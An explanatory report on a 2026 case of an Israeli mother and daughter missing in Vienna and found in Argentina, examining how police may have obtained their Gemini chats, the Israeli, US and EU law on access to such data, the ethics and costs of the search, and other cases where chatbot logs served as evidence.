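The phone may never have saved the full Gemini conversation. Flash memory better explains recovery from an older home computer with an unencrypted drive, where a browser might have saved part of a page and later deleted it. Ynetnews also pointed out that data can remain on a company's servers, which fits what is known about Gemini much better.

### The likelier sources in this case

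Police have not explained how they obtained the conversations, so this is inference. The women's phones are the least likely source. The women took their phones when they left the Vienna apartment, and no published account describes police finding those phones during the search. Police are also unlikely to have got the chatbot questions from the women's new phones, because the police representative in Argentina spoke to the women only briefly and N12 reported the questions the next day.

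Police still seem to have known a good deal about what was on the old phones. They knew the women had removed apps, and they had a message from the daughter to her mother. An online account, a backup or a computer that shared data with the phones would explain both. So investigators may not have had the phones, even though Ynet reported that information had been deleted from them.

The Google account is the most likely source of the chats. If the women had deleted them in July or August, Google's normal deletion process would still have been under way during the search. This is less likely for older conversations. Kikar HaShabbat reported that the mother had been preparing for more than a year, and a chat she deleted in autumn 2025 should have been gone even from Google's backups by August 2026. But the reported question about buying a phone probably came shortly before the trip or at its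 start, well within the two months.

Another possibility is that the chats were never deleted from the account. N12 reported only that the women had tried to delete their AI search history. Someone who removes the Gemini app from a phone, or clears the phone's browser history, may reasonably think this deletes the conversations too. But they would still be in Gemini Apps Activity, where anyone signed in to the account could open them. In that case police needed no special recovery technique, and the journalist may have used "recovered" to mean "found".

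The family had the passwords for the computer and tablet at home. If either device was still signed in to the right account, Google Takeout could have supplied the full text of any remaining chats, with exact times. If the women had properly deleted the chats, investigators might still have found an old page open on the computer, some temporary browser files or a record of visits to Gemini, but probably not a complete conversation.

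A home computer might also have led police to a Google search history, which Google keeps separately from Gemini chats. Questions typed into Google Search could have survived after someone deleted everything in Gemini. The early reports referred to "searches", but Walla named Gemini, so this explanation works only if its reporters or their source confused the two services.

The published details don't show whether police got the chats from Google or from a device at home. The newspapers printed the women's questions but none of Gemini's answers. That could be because police had only an incomplete record, such as text saved by a keyboard or browser, but it could equally be because they had a full account download and the person who spoke to N12 mentioned only the questions. Dates would be more helpful, because if police had the exact time of each question, they probably got the chats from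 the account, either directly from Google or through a device that was still signed in.

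## What law lets police obtain a missing person's conversations?

Police usually need to suspect a crime before they can read what someone has written, but a missing adult may not have committed a crime or been the victim of one. This difficulty arose early in the case. Ynet's *Disappearance of Israeli mother, daughter in Vienna not 'criminal', police say* reports that on the evening of Wednesday 12 August, two days before the search ended, an Austrian newspaper cited the Vienna police as seeing "no indication of a criminal offense".

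Israeli and American law both make an exception when a life may be in danger. The Israeli exception covers only metadata. The American one also covers content, but it allows a company to hand over data rather than requiring it to. The European Union's new rules on electronic evidence cover only criminal proceedings and began to apply four days after police found the women.

It is less clear whether the Israeli police suspected a crime. Tamari (2026), in *Gag order imposed on Vienna missing women probe*, reported on Thursday morning that a preliminary Israeli review had found signs that the women had not been abducted. The Jerusalem Post's *Police impose gag order on Israeli mother, daughter vanishing in Vienna* reported that police had also looked into the embezzlement rumour on Wednesday and ruled it out after initial checks. But the family insisted that there was no basis for ruling out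 a terrorist attack. An investigator needs grounds for suspicion when asking a judge for an order, so a request early in the week could have cited a feared abduction, but that would have been much harder to argue by Friday.

Most accounts say the family reported the disappearance on Tuesday 11 August, but Ynet wrote that relatives went to their local police station on Sunday 9 August, and that the station passed the report to the police's international division. If Ynet is right, police had two more days to ask companies to keep data. On that Sunday, even a temporary Gemini chat from the Friday evening would still have been within Google's 72-hour limit.

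### Israel: metadata in an emergency

Israel's Communications Data Law, passed in 2007, lets police obtain three kinds of records from telecommunications companies. Subscriber data identify the customer and the device and show how the customer pays. Traffic data show who contacted whom, when and for how long. Location data show where a phone was. The law's definitions exclude the content of any message.

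Police normally apply in writing to a magistrates' court for an order. The judge can grant it to save or protect a life, to investigate or prevent offences, to find and prosecute offenders, or to confiscate property. Because saving a life is a separate ground, police looking for a missing person do not have to allege an offence. The order can cover past records for as long a period as the judge allows, and future records for up to 30 days.

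When the need is too urgent to wait for a court order, a senior officer can approve the request instead of a judge if the data are needed to save a life, prevent a serious crime or identify the person who committed one. The permit lasts at most 24 hours, and the company must hand over the records without delay.

Civil liberties campaigners and the Israel Bar challenged the law. In *Association for Civil Rights in Israel v. Israel Police* (2012), seven justices of the High Court of Justice dismissed the petitions but read the police powers narrowly. Police could not use them to gather general intelligence, and officers were to issue urgent permits sparingly, in extreme cases. The court accepted that the law infringed privacy even though it did not cover the content of conversations, because a record of someone's contacts and movements can reveal their health or sexual preferences. Dorit Beinisch,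 the court's retired president, who wrote the main opinion, called the line between content and other data "somewhat artificial".

Urgent permits have nevertheless become routine. Israel's State Comptroller (2026), who audits public bodies, published police figures in a special report on wiretaps and communications data. The latest full year they cover is 2021.

| Permits and orders for communications data | 2017 | 2021 |
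|---|---|---|
| Urgent permits to save a life | 7,193 | 9,991 |
| Urgent permits to prevent a serious crime or find the offender | 6,557 | 6,085 |
| Court orders | 27,033 | 41,207 |

Police issued about 27 life-saving permits a day in 2021. The Comptroller lists the search for missing people among the police tasks that rely on such data, but the figures do not separate these searches from other emergencies, such as suicide threats. Under the ordinary procedure, courts refused only 755 of 177,654 requests from 2017 to 2021, or 0.42 per cent.

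The Comptroller's auditors examined 275 reports on urgent permits that five officers in the Jerusalem district wrote between January 2022 and March 2023, and found faults in 273. Some did not identify the phone, the purpose or the reason for the urgency. Officers gave approval orally and filled in the form afterwards, although the law requires a written permit wherever possible. Their only training for the role was watching a presentation.

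The Comptroller also found about 630 permits from 2019 to 2021 that repeated an earlier request about the same target within three to 72 hours. This raised a concern that police were using new permits to avoid going to court. Police rejected the criticism, saying a second permit could be justified, for instance when new information arrived about a danger to life. In the 2012 case, two of the seven justices had thought that an officer should not be able to renew a permit after 24 hours.

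The minister's reports to parliament had covered only the law's first four years. In November 2024 the Knesset amended the law's section on reporting and deleted the words "temporary provision" from its heading, so newer figures should follow.

In this case, the urgent procedure explains how police traced the phones much better than it explains how they obtained the chats. Israel National News reported that police in Israel and Austria had obtained location data that placed the phones near a Vienna railway station. An Israeli phone company could supply some of that data. But the law covers only the databases of authorised telecommunications providers, such as phone and internet companies, and a chatbot company is not obviously one of them. Even if a court read the definition broadly enough to include Google, police would receive the time of a conversation and the device used, but not what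 the women asked.

### Israel: computers and production orders

Police need a different power to read content. Israel's Arrest and Search Ordinance dates from 1969, and the Knesset later amended it to cover computers. Section 23A requires police to get a judge's order before searching computer material. The order must expressly permit access, state the purposes and conditions of the search, and not harm privacy more than necessary. This rule applies to anything stored on the computer, including messages, photographs and saved pages.

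For years police also searched phones and computers without an order if the person under investigation agreed. On 31 August 2025 the Supreme Court ruled that consent was not enough, according to the US Library of Congress' case note *Israel* (2025). Justice Noam Solberg reasoned that a phone holds detailed information about the lives of its owner and many other people, and that a citizen facing the police may not feel free to refuse. The court gave the state 18 months, until the end of February 2027, to end the practice or pass legislation.

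The search for the women therefore fell within the transition period, but the old practice does not fit the search well because it relied on the informed consent of the person under investigation, and neither woman was there to give it. A relative could help police get into a computer by supplying a password, but that does not settle whether the relative could also waive the women's privacy. The petitioner in the 2025 case had doubted that even the owner of a device could waive the rights of others whose messages were on it.

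Relatives who search a missing person's accounts themselves also run a legal risk. Israel's Computer Law of 1995 makes unlawful access to computer material an offence, and the Supreme Court has held that this covers any access without proper consent, even if no password protected the material, according to the Council of Europe's *Status regarding Budapest Convention*. The statute as described there has no exemption for families, though a prosecutor seems unlikely to charge a frightened relative who opened a missing woman's account, and Israeli criminal law has a defence of necessity.

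Police can also ask a court for a production order against whoever holds the data. Under section 43 of the same ordinance, a court can order any person to produce computer material needed for a criminal investigation or court proceeding, according to the Council of Europe's *Information on Parties*. Israeli courts have held that the section also lets them order a company to preserve data. If a user had deleted a chat, a preservation order could stop the provider from erasing it while police argued about access. But section 43 has no separate ground for saving a life, so it is poorly suited to a disappearance with no suspected offence.

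Another Israeli law, a 2005 amendment to the Police Ordinance, lets an officer enter a place when entry is vital to save a life or property, even if no crime is suspected. The officer may use reasonable force if necessary. Police could use this power to open the door of a flat where they feared someone lay injured. But reading a laptop they found inside would be a search of computer material, which requires a judge's approval under section 23A.

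### What the gag order covered

The gag order barred publication of any detail of the investigation until 13 September, but did not give police access to any data. Police warned that publishing such details would be a criminal offence. The Rishon LeZion Magistrates' Court approved the order on Thursday 13 August at the request of Lahav 433's economic-crime unit, Tamari reported. The case had moved to Lahav 433 the evening before, which may be why the order is sometimes dated to the Wednesday.

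N12 nevertheless reported the chatbot questions on 15 August, four weeks before that date. The court may have lifted or narrowed the order after police found the women, since publicity could no longer disrupt the search.

Other secrecy rules last longer. Under the Communications Data Law, a telecommunications company needs a court's permission to tell a customer about a police request, and doing so without permission is an offence punishable by up to two years in prison. Courts can also forbid the recipient of a section 43 order from telling the person it concerns. So if Google did receive an Israeli order, its silence may not have been voluntary.

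### The United States: a warrant or an emergency

Google and OpenAI are American companies, and the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what they can give to governments. Israel's High Court of Justice explained in its 2012 judgment that American investigators can get a customer's identifying details with an administrative subpoena, but need a judge's search warrant for the content of messages. Congress wrote the Act for email and remote data storage. How well it fits chatbot conversations is open to argument, although a stored chat history closely resembles the material the Act was meant to protect.

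Before issuing a warrant, an American judge must find probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. A worrying absence is not enough, so police cannot get a warrant just because an adult has stopped answering messages, taken her belongings and left a rented flat.

Foreign police cannot apply for the warrant themselves, so they normally request mutual legal assistance, the formal procedure by which one state gathers evidence for another. Israel's justice authorities would send the request to the US Department of Justice, an American prosecutor would take it to a judge, and Google would return the data through the same offices. This often takes months. Some countries have agreements with the United States that let their authorities send orders directly to American companies. The agreements with Britain and Australia were the first to take effect. These agreements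 are for serious crime, so one would not have solved the problem here either.

The Act's emergency exception does not require a crime. Under section 2702, a provider may disclose content to a government agency if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. The danger could come from an abductor, an accident or an intention to commit suicide. Police describe the emergency and the account, and the provider's staff decide whether the facts are convincing and how much to release. They can refuse, because the exception permits disclosure that the Act otherwise prohibits but does not require it. Google's published policy on government requests has long listed missing-person cases as an example of such emergencies.

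For this purpose, the Act defines a government agency as an American one. A provider can give a foreign police force metadata directly, but has a much weaker legal basis for sending it the content of conversations. The safer route is through an American agency such as the FBI, which can make the emergency request and pass on what it receives. The Council of Europe has asked governments about both legal assistance and direct requests to providers, and since 2014 has encouraged them to set up emergency procedures for cases where life is at risk.

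Israel already had a suitable channel through the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime whose members keep a contact point open day and night for urgent requests about electronic evidence. Israel's contact point is Lahav 433, the unit that took over the search. Formally, the network exists for criminal cases, but the unit's officers would have known whom to call. They could also have asked their American counterparts to have Google preserve the account. Under American law, such a request can preserve existing data for 90 days, and can be renewed, while investigators seek authority to read the data.

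An Israeli court order served on Google's office in Israel would be quicker than legal assistance. Ynetnews reported that companies with a physical presence in the country face different local procedures from those operating mainly from abroad. An Israeli court therefore has more leverage over Google than over a company with no local staff. But the American restriction on content would still apply, and the Council of Europe records no agreement between the Israeli government and the providers that would settle conflicts between an Israeli order and American law.

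Google and OpenAI regularly publish counts of the government requests they receive, and both count emergency requests separately. Google also breaks its figures down by country. An Israeli emergency request made in August 2026 should therefore be included in the figures for the second half of that year, although one that reached Google through the FBI would probably be counted as American. Because the reports do not identify individual cases, they could show how common such requests are but not whether police made one in this case.

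### When providers contact police themselves

The emergency exception also lets a provider send a conversation to the authorities before police ask for it, for example if automated checks or reviewers find one that suggests someone is about to be killed. That disclosure is optional, but American law requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, which passes the report on to police.

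Companies also set their own thresholds for sharing conversations with police. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers could refer a conversation to police if they found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. At that time it was not referring cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. Google's emergency policy similarly allows disclosure to prevent death or serious physical harm.

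The reported questions in this case fall well short of those thresholds. Asking how to buy a phone without identification, or which countries have no extradition agreement with Israel, does not threaten anyone. A reviewer might wonder about fraud but would have no emergency to report. To alert police unprompted, Google would also have had to connect the questions with a disappearance that had not yet happened or had only just come to light. In discussing how police might have obtained the data, Ynetnews mentioned a court order and an examination of the device, but not an alert from Google.

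### The European Union's new orders

On 18 August 2026, the EU's e-Evidence Regulation began to apply in every member state except Denmark. Before then, an Austrian prosecutor who wanted data from a company in Ireland generally had to go through the Irish authorities. Now the prosecutor can send an order directly to the company's designated office or legal representative there, as CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* explains. The regulation covers communications services and certain online and cloud services that store data for their users, which could well include chatbots that save users' conversations.

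A European Production Order requires the company to hand over data within ten days, or within eight hours in an emergency. A European Preservation Order requires it to immediately stop deleting data and keep it for 60 days, which an authority can extend by 30, according to *E-Evidence Regulation*, a guide by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that providers also had to name a permanent contact point in the EU by 18 August.

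The eight-hour deadline only speeds up an order that the authority already has grounds to issue. eucrim's *E-evidence Regulation and Directive Published* gives the regulation's full title, which limits it to evidence "in criminal proceedings" and the enforcement of prison sentences that follow them. The regulation therefore doesn't cover a disappearance with no suspected offence. An order for the content of conversations also requires the suspected offence to be fairly serious. If police reasonably suspect an abduction, they can open criminal proceedings and use the eight-hour deadline, but they lose that basis if they no longer suspect one.

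Under the regulation, a judicial authority must issue an order for particular data, which the company then retrieves and sends. The order is "direct" because it bypasses the authorities of the other country. *The secrets you told AI could land you in prison* (Elbashan, 2026), published in the newspaper Israel Hayom, overstates this by saying that the regulation gives judicial authorities direct access to chatbot logs. Israeli police cannot issue such an order because Israel is not a member state.

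A companion directive, which governs where providers must appoint their representatives, had applied since 18 February 2026, according to the European Commission. In late March, the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported that they had fully written it into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026).

### Which routes fit this case?

The table compares the routes on the facts known about the week of the search.

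| Route | Could it reach the conversations? | Did it need a suspected crime? | Was it quick enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli urgent permit | No, only telecommunications metadata | No, if a life was in danger | Yes |
| Judge's order to search a computer at home | Yes, if the chats were on it or in an account open on it | Normally part of a criminal investigation | Yes |
| Israeli production order to Google | In principle, but US law restricts Google | Yes, unless for another court proceeding | Doubtful |
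| US warrant through legal assistance | Yes | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Emergency disclosure by Google | Yes, most safely through a US agency | No | Yes |
| EU production order | Probably | Yes | No, it did not yet apply |

Two official routes are plausible: a search of a device at home and an emergency disclosure. Both have problems, and police have not said which they used, or whether they used both.

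Emergency disclosure fits the law best because it requires no offence and can produce content within hours. Early in the week, the two women had stopped answering a family they normally wrote to every day, and an official told Ynet that the situation "does not smell good". Google could easily have believed that their lives were in danger. The case for disclosure would have weakened from Wednesday, as police in both countries began to say that the women might have left by choice, which a full and honest request would have had to mention.

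A search in Israel would have avoided the American rules. Police would have needed a judge's approval, and they were dealing with a magistrates' court by Thursday morning at the latest. They also had an investigation that could support a search order, since Lahav 433 had taken over the case and its officers had considered both abduction and theft. If a computer was still signed in to the right account, a judge could have approved access to what it displayed. Google would not have had to decide anything and might not have known that police were involved.

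A relative's remark makes this somewhat more likely. The Jerusalem Post reported that the relative told an Israeli radio station on the Wednesday that the women's Google account showed the phone's last position. This suggests that someone in the family or the police could already see at least some of the data in a Google account. The evidence is limited, though, because relatives can share their locations through Google without being able to open one another's accounts, and the speaker may have been repeating what police had told the family.

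Section 23A restricts searches by the police, and it is not obvious how it would apply if a relative or volunteer opened the account first and showed police the chats, for instance in a screenshot. Police would then have needed an order to look further themselves.

The routes would also have left different records. A search order would be in a court file, with the judge's stated purposes and conditions. After an emergency disclosure, Google and the requesting agency would each have a record of the request, but no judge would have had to see it. If a relative looked at an open laptop, the only record might be an entry in the account's activity log.

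## Should police search for adults who have chosen to leave?

An adult is generally free to leave home, stop answering messages and keep her whereabouts private. But when relatives report her missing, police cannot tell whether she left by choice or is injured, so they may have to search before they know that she wants to be left alone. It was reasonable to search for these two women when their family reported them missing. The scale of the search was harder to defend by the end of the week, and much of the publicity after the women were safe was even harder to defend.

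### When police guidance calls for a search

Police in England and Wales use guidance from the College of Policing. *Missing-persons* (2016, last updated July 2026) states that "Adults with capacity have a legal right to go missing." Capacity means the ability to understand and make the decision in question. The European Convention on Human Rights requires officers to respect private and family life, but also to act on a real and immediate risk to someone's life. Officers have no legal duty to investigate every report. If relatives have lost touch with someone after a family breakdown and nothing points to harm, officers can refer the relatives to other organisations.

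Officers decide how much to do by estimating the risk. The College of Policing's *Risk identification, assessment and management* (2016) sets out four levels.

| Risk level | Expected harm | Usual police response |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Very low risk of any harm | Agree with the caller who will do what, and perhaps wait for a while |
| Low | Possible but minimal | Make proportionate enquiries |
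| Medium | Likely but not significant | Actively try to trace the person, with other agencies |
| High | Significant harm very likely | Almost always send officers immediately |

The College advises against numerical scores, because a single fact can justify an urgent response. It treats behaviour that is "out of character" as a possible sign of trouble, but only if the officer records what was unusual and why. The women's relatives could have provided those details. The women had suddenly gone silent and missed their flight, and Ynet reported that they had ordered a meal in Vienna and never collected it. An English officer with those facts would probably have rated the case at least medium risk.

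The empty apartment and the footage of the women leaving with nobody else made an abduction less likely, but did not show whether they were at risk. The College's guidance on investigations distinguishes a hypothesis, which explains what happened, from a risk assessment, which estimates how much harm may follow. Someone who planned her own departure may still be suicidal or under another person's control. Police could therefore believe fairly early that the women had left deliberately and still have a reason to check on them.

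Austrian law, by contrast, lists the grounds for a search. Under *§ 24 SPG Fahndung*, as reproduced by JUSLINE, police must try to locate a missing person if officers fear suicide, violence or an accident, or if a mental impairment has left the person helpless or seriously dangerous to others. Other grounds cover arrest orders, children and certain court decisions. An adult's unexplained absence is not enough by itself. The length of the absence makes no difference either, according to *Vermisst. Gesucht. Gefunden* (2015), a leaflet from the Bundeskriminalamt, Austria's federal criminal police.

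Some German police use an even narrower definition. Polizei Bremerhaven's *What should I do if someone goes missing?* counts adults as missing only if there is a known source of danger, such as suicidal tendencies or serious illness. In England, anyone whose whereabouts cannot be established counts as missing. The difference in practice is probably smaller than the definitions suggest, because English police can respond to a very low-risk report by agreeing to wait.

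### What the family may learn

When English police find a missing adult, they should tell the person who reported her missing that they have found her. They must not tell that person, or any relative or friend, where she is unless she agrees. The College of Policing's *Investigation* (2016) makes an exception when officers need to share her location with other authorities to prevent serious harm. It also warns officers that the person who made the report may have had an ulterior motive.

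German practice is similar. According to a leaflet from the Brandenburg police, officers tell relatives only what the missing person wants them to know, which may or may not include where the person is. If the person is well and no offence has taken place, the police close the case.

Austria had an equivalent rule for adults whom another country had listed as missing in the Schengen Information System, a database that European police forces share. Under JUSLINE's *§ 37 EU-PolKG Ausschreibung von Abgängigen*, Austrian police needed the adult's consent before passing on her whereabouts, but could always report that they had found her. That provision lapsed in March 2023, when new EU rules for the database took effect. Under those rules, police also need the adult's consent before giving her details to her family.

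For most families the urgent question is whether the person is alive, and police can answer it without revealing where she is. In Argentina, the Israeli officer helped the daughter speak to relatives herself, so she could choose what to tell them. But by then the Israeli police were telling the public which country she was in.

### How the three police forces acted

Vienna's police made internal inquiries and checked hospitals together with the Israeli diplomatic mission. According to an N12 report relayed by The Jerusalem Post, they did not launch an official public search because they lacked legal grounds. Neither outlet named the legal obstacle, but the Bundeskriminalamt's *Informationsblatt über Langzeitabgängigkeit*, a 2017 information sheet, probably explains it. Austrian police generally have no authority to publish a missing adult's details, so relatives have to spread the word themselves.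 The exception is when the missing person's court-appointed representative consents. For a missing child, a parent's consent is enough.

This restraint applied only to publicity, and Austrian police still looked for the women. They reportedly found their names on the flight to Argentina. The Austrian rule gives missing adults little protection from publicity by anyone other than the police. In this case, the women's faces became public because the Israeli embassy in Vienna issued its own appeal for help.

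The Argentine authorities allowed only a short, consensual interview. Ynetnews described its purpose as checking on the women's condition and finding out how they had come to be there. The women could in principle have declined, but that would have been difficult with police officers boarding their bus and a camera recording. A police spokesman said the women had been very emotional and had hugged the Israeli officer. This suggests that the meeting was friendly, though the account comes from the officer's employer.

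Israel did far more than the other two countries. Its police said they had carried out hundreds of investigative actions and that the operation showed their ability "to operate anywhere in the world", The Jerusalem Post reported. After officers had spoken to the women, a police source told Cohen that investigators had known the two had apparently left of their own free will but had needed to make sure, and that "from this point on, it is their decision."

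It is less clear that the police then stopped. N12 reported on the Friday night that the investigation was over, but on Saturday a senior official told Ynetnews that it was continuing in Israel because the motive was still unknown. The official named no suspected offence. English guidance would support some further questions, since officers there are supposed to find out why a person went missing and whether she is likely to come to harm again. But the two women could best answer those questions, and they had already told the officer what they were willing to say. Looking further into their finances without suspecting a crime is hard to reconcile with the statement that the decision was theirs.

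The Israeli police also seem to have kept the family less informed than the press. Relatives said on the Wednesday that police had not told them about the phone-location results the media were already reporting. English guidance calls for a named contact who gives the family regular updates, which would have taken few resources in an operation of this size.

### The case for searching

At the start of the week, police could not exclude kidnapping, coercion or an attack. On Friday, the family still wanted every possibility, including terrorism, examined until evidence ruled it out. Police could not meet that standard in most disappearances. In this case, a short conversation with the women could come close to meeting it, which is a good argument for completing the search even after the flight record turned up.

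Police also had to consider two people's safety. When a mother and daughter leave together, one may be under pressure from the other or from somebody else. The affectionate message that police recovered from the daughter made this less likely, but she sent it before the trip, so police could not tell from it what had happened since.

Police have good reason to take reports of missing adults seriously. *Evidence APPG for runaway and missing children and adults* (2020), a submission to a parliamentary inquiry by the British charity Missing People, cites research that up to 80 per cent of adults who go missing have mental health concerns, diagnosed or not. The charity's own research found that 75 per cent of missing adults came to harm while away. About one in three experienced sexual assault or harassment, and almost one in four experienced physical violence or force. The charity also reports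 that almost 1,000 people a year die while missing.

British police receive more than 300,000 reports of missing incidents a year, according to another document from Missing People. That is roughly one death for every 300 incidents. The ratio is crude because the incidents include children and people who go missing repeatedly, and the risk to a particular adult may be much higher or lower. But a risk of about that size would justify an early check on someone who has suddenly stopped answering.

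Most disappearances end quickly. In 2015/16, according to Britain's National Crime Agency, 76 per cent ended within 24 hours and only 3 per cent lasted longer than a week. The two women had been out of contact for a week when police found them. The usual assumption that a missing person will soon turn up was therefore much weaker by the Friday than on the first evening.

### The case against

The same research gives weaker support for a large search when adults have apparently chosen to leave. The 80 per cent figure is an upper estimate and covers anything from a passing crisis to a severe illness. Most people with a mental health problem can still decide where to live. The harm figures come from a charity arguing against a reduced police response to low-risk cases, and they do not show how much of the harm a search would have prevented. The College lists abuse, family conflict and money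 trouble among the reasons people leave, and someone who leaves for one of these reasons may also come to harm if she is made to return.

A search intrudes on a missing person's privacy even when it succeeds. Investigators in this case examined the women's messages, money and movements, and reportedly their questions to Gemini. Under English guidance, officers must ask whether each such step is necessary and proportionate, and they do not always have a legal right to a missing person's online data. Significant concern for the person's safety can justify access, but the justification for reading more weakens as that concern falls.

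The search was also expensive, although police have not published its cost. If all 300 investigators and intelligence staff had worked full time from Tuesday to Friday, they would have spent 1,200 working days on it. The true number is probably lower, but even a fraction of that is a lot of police time for two adults who turned out to be safe, though nobody knew on Tuesday how the case would end.

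People fleeing abuse face the greatest risk from being found. An abusive partner or relative can report somebody missing to find her, and will often sound as worried as anyone else. The College therefore tells officers to consider whether the report may be malicious before they ask a bank for records. Nothing published suggests that anyone in this family had such a motive. But at the start of a search, police often cannot rule that out, just as they cannot rule out a kidnapping. If they routinely tell families or the public where they have found an adult, some of the people they find will be in more danger than before.

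Vered Zelicha (2026), in an opinion article in the Israeli newspaper Maariv, proposed a confidential way for adults to report that they are safe without revealing where they are or why they left. This could have made most of the search unnecessary if the women had known about and trusted it. But an abductor could force a victim to use it, so somebody would still have to speak to the person and judge whether she was answering freely. It also wouldn't help people who are ill, injured or unaware that anybody is looking for them.

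Police could have made a smaller check here too. English guidance lets officers interview a found person by phone or video when a police visit might do harm. Once Argentine officers had reached the bus, they could have put the women in touch with a Hebrew speaker by phone. Sending the Israeli representative made the conversation easier and probably more reliable, and his journey cannot have been a large part of the cost. A private conversation with him would have been a proportionate end to the search.

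### The video and the rumours

Police released footage of officers boarding the bus and approaching the women, according to The Yeshiva World's *MYSTERY SOLVED*. Ynetnews' *‘They hugged him’* (2026) describes a second video, which appeared on the Saturday evening and showed the women with the Israeli officer outside the bus. No published account mentions the women agreeing to the filming or the release.

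Police had some reason to announce the result. The family and an embassy had asked the public for help, many people feared an abduction, and a clear statement could stop the search parties and the speculation. But a written statement that the women were safe and had left voluntarily would have been enough. The video also showed their faces and their distress, and the announcements revealed which country they were in while they were still travelling, though police did withhold their destination. In England, officers could not have told even the family which country the women were in without the women's consent.

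Gilad Semama, the head of the Privacy Protection Authority, made a similar distinction when ordering the police inquiry in October. Harari reported that Semama accepted that the public should hear that missing people were safe, but objected to videos of them "at vulnerable moments" and to details of their movements and finances after police had found them. He thought the apparent harm to their privacy was real and had no legitimate justification. The disclosures also appeared to breach the police's own procedures.

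The authority ordered the police to explain this case and draw general lessons for similar ones. It also demanded to know how the videos reached the media. Part of the answer is that police openly released the bus footage. It is more important to know who approved the release and whether that person considered the women's privacy.

Harari quoted no police response. Walla headlined its brief item "the police will check", but this seems to refer to the authority's order, not to a reply from police. Much earlier, on 17 August, Shai Friedman (2026) had argued in a Ynet opinion column, *The new reality show of the summer* (translated title), that police had got carried away with ratings and public relations. The statement about operating anywhere in the world gives that criticism some support, since it advertised the force and contained no information about the women's safety.

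Police also helped the rumours about the mother's employer persist. The gag order made it harder for anyone to correct them with facts from the investigation. After police had ruled out theft, a police source mentioned the convicted bank employee, though only to describe an early suspicion. Newspapers could then attribute the comparison to police, and a reader who skimmed the article might remember the conviction but not that police had ruled out theft.

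A rumour of this kind can outlast the search. English police are supposed to discuss with relatives whether a social media appeal will leave a "difficult and unwanted footprint". If someone returns after a breakdown or a family dispute, an employer or landlord may be able to read about it for years. Police and relatives can limit this by publishing only what might help someone recognise the missing person and by removing the appeal afterwards, although they cannot remove copies other people have made.

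### Who should pay for the search?

The family raised about 260,000 shekels, roughly 100,000 dollars, through crowdfunding during the search. The money was probably meant to help pay for the family's own search, since a private company and a volunteer rescue organisation were working with them. After police found the women, relatives reasonably promised to return all of it to the donors. Nothing suggests that the appeal was dishonest, as the relatives who made it did not know that the women had left by choice.

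Making the women repay the state's costs would be much harder to justify. Boki Katzman (2026), in a Ynet column whose title translates as *The right to run away does not remove responsibility for the consequences*, argued that the public should not bear such enormous expenses. Katzman suggested that the women may have had a legal duty to reduce the damage if they knew about the search.

Katzman's argument depends on the women having known how large the search was, which nobody has established. According to the police spokesman, when they met the officer they were most moved to hear that "an entire country is worried about you". That fits with them not having known, but does not prove it. The women also did not choose to deploy 300 people, and the duty to reduce damage normally falls on whoever is claiming compensation, which here would be the state.

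People who leave still have a moral reason to send one message saying they are safe, and the daughter's apology to her relatives suggests that she recognised this. Billing people for the search would be a poor way to enforce it. It would frighten people who have left a violent home and may have good reason to contact nobody, and it might lead someone in difficulty to stay hidden once a search had begun.

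### The mistake in Namibia

The women were still so well known in October that the press mistook two strangers for them. On the morning of 7 October, Israeli media reported that the mother and daughter were under arrest in Namibia on suspicion of holding forged passports. Rabbi Yosef Rahimi, Chabad's representative there, took food and water to the police station for them and found that the detainees were two Iranians who spoke no Hebrew. The real mother and daughter landed back in Israel that afternoon.

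The press was only partly responsible for the error. According to Israel National News' *After intercontinental saga* (2026), the Israeli police were also told of the arrest by their representative in Africa. It is unclear who first misidentified the women. They were also a mother and daughter and apparently presented themselves as Israelis, so someone may have matched them to the famous case without checking a photograph or fingerprints. Rahimi told reporters that they carried forged Israeli passports, while The Jerusalem Post reported that the passports were Hungarian. The Post also reported that Namibian officials asked Israel's consulate in South Africa to verify who the women were. That was the right check, but the names were in the news before the consulate answered.

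For several hours, two women whom police had cleared in August were publicly linked to a crime on a continent where they had not been arrested. Corrections followed the same day, but reporters learned when the women's flight would land and waited at the terminal exit. The women walked past without speaking to them.

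## What have chatbot conversations proved in other investigations?

Investigators have mostly used chatbot conversations to show what someone knew, felt or worried about. In cases from 2025 and 2026, chats supported a murder charge in Seoul, a finding of stalking in Italy and an arson prosecution in California, and American agents used them as one way to look for an unidentified suspect. None of the four cases involved finding a missing person. In each case police or prosecutors also had other evidence, and the chats would probably not have been enough on their own.

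### The Palisades fire

On 1 January 2025 a small fire broke out on a hillside above Pacific Palisades, in Los Angeles. Firefighters thought they had put it out. Federal investigators later concluded that it had smouldered underground until 7 January, when strong winds turned it into the Palisades fire, which killed 12 people. Prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver who had been on the hill the night the first fire broke out, with starting it.

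Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant’s State of Mind* that agents had obtained more than 40 search warrants for the defendant's home, car and digital records. The lead agent reviewed more than 8,000 of his interactions with ChatGPT. Some dated from summer 2025, months after agents had seized his devices, so those must have come from his online account or a device he used later.

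The question that received the most attention came during Rinderknecht's call to 911. According to an agent's affidavit in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), he got through at about 12:17 a.m., some five minutes after cameras first captured the fire. While on the call, he typed, "Are you at fault if a fire is lift because of your cigarettes", apparently meaning "lit". ChatGPT answered yes and explained why. He was also recording his phone's screen, so investigators had the question on video. The agent concluded that he wanted proof that he had tried to help, and a more innocent explanation for the fire.

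Prosecutors used older chats to suggest a motive. Rinderknecht had asked ChatGPT why he was so angry all the time, and asked for dozens of pictures of rich people enjoying themselves while others suffered. He swore at the chatbot when it told him the scenes he wanted were too violent, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect’s Vision of Burning City* (2026). Judge Anne Hwang told jurors they could consider his ChatGPT records as evidence of motive, state of mind or intent, but not as evidence that he had lit the fire.

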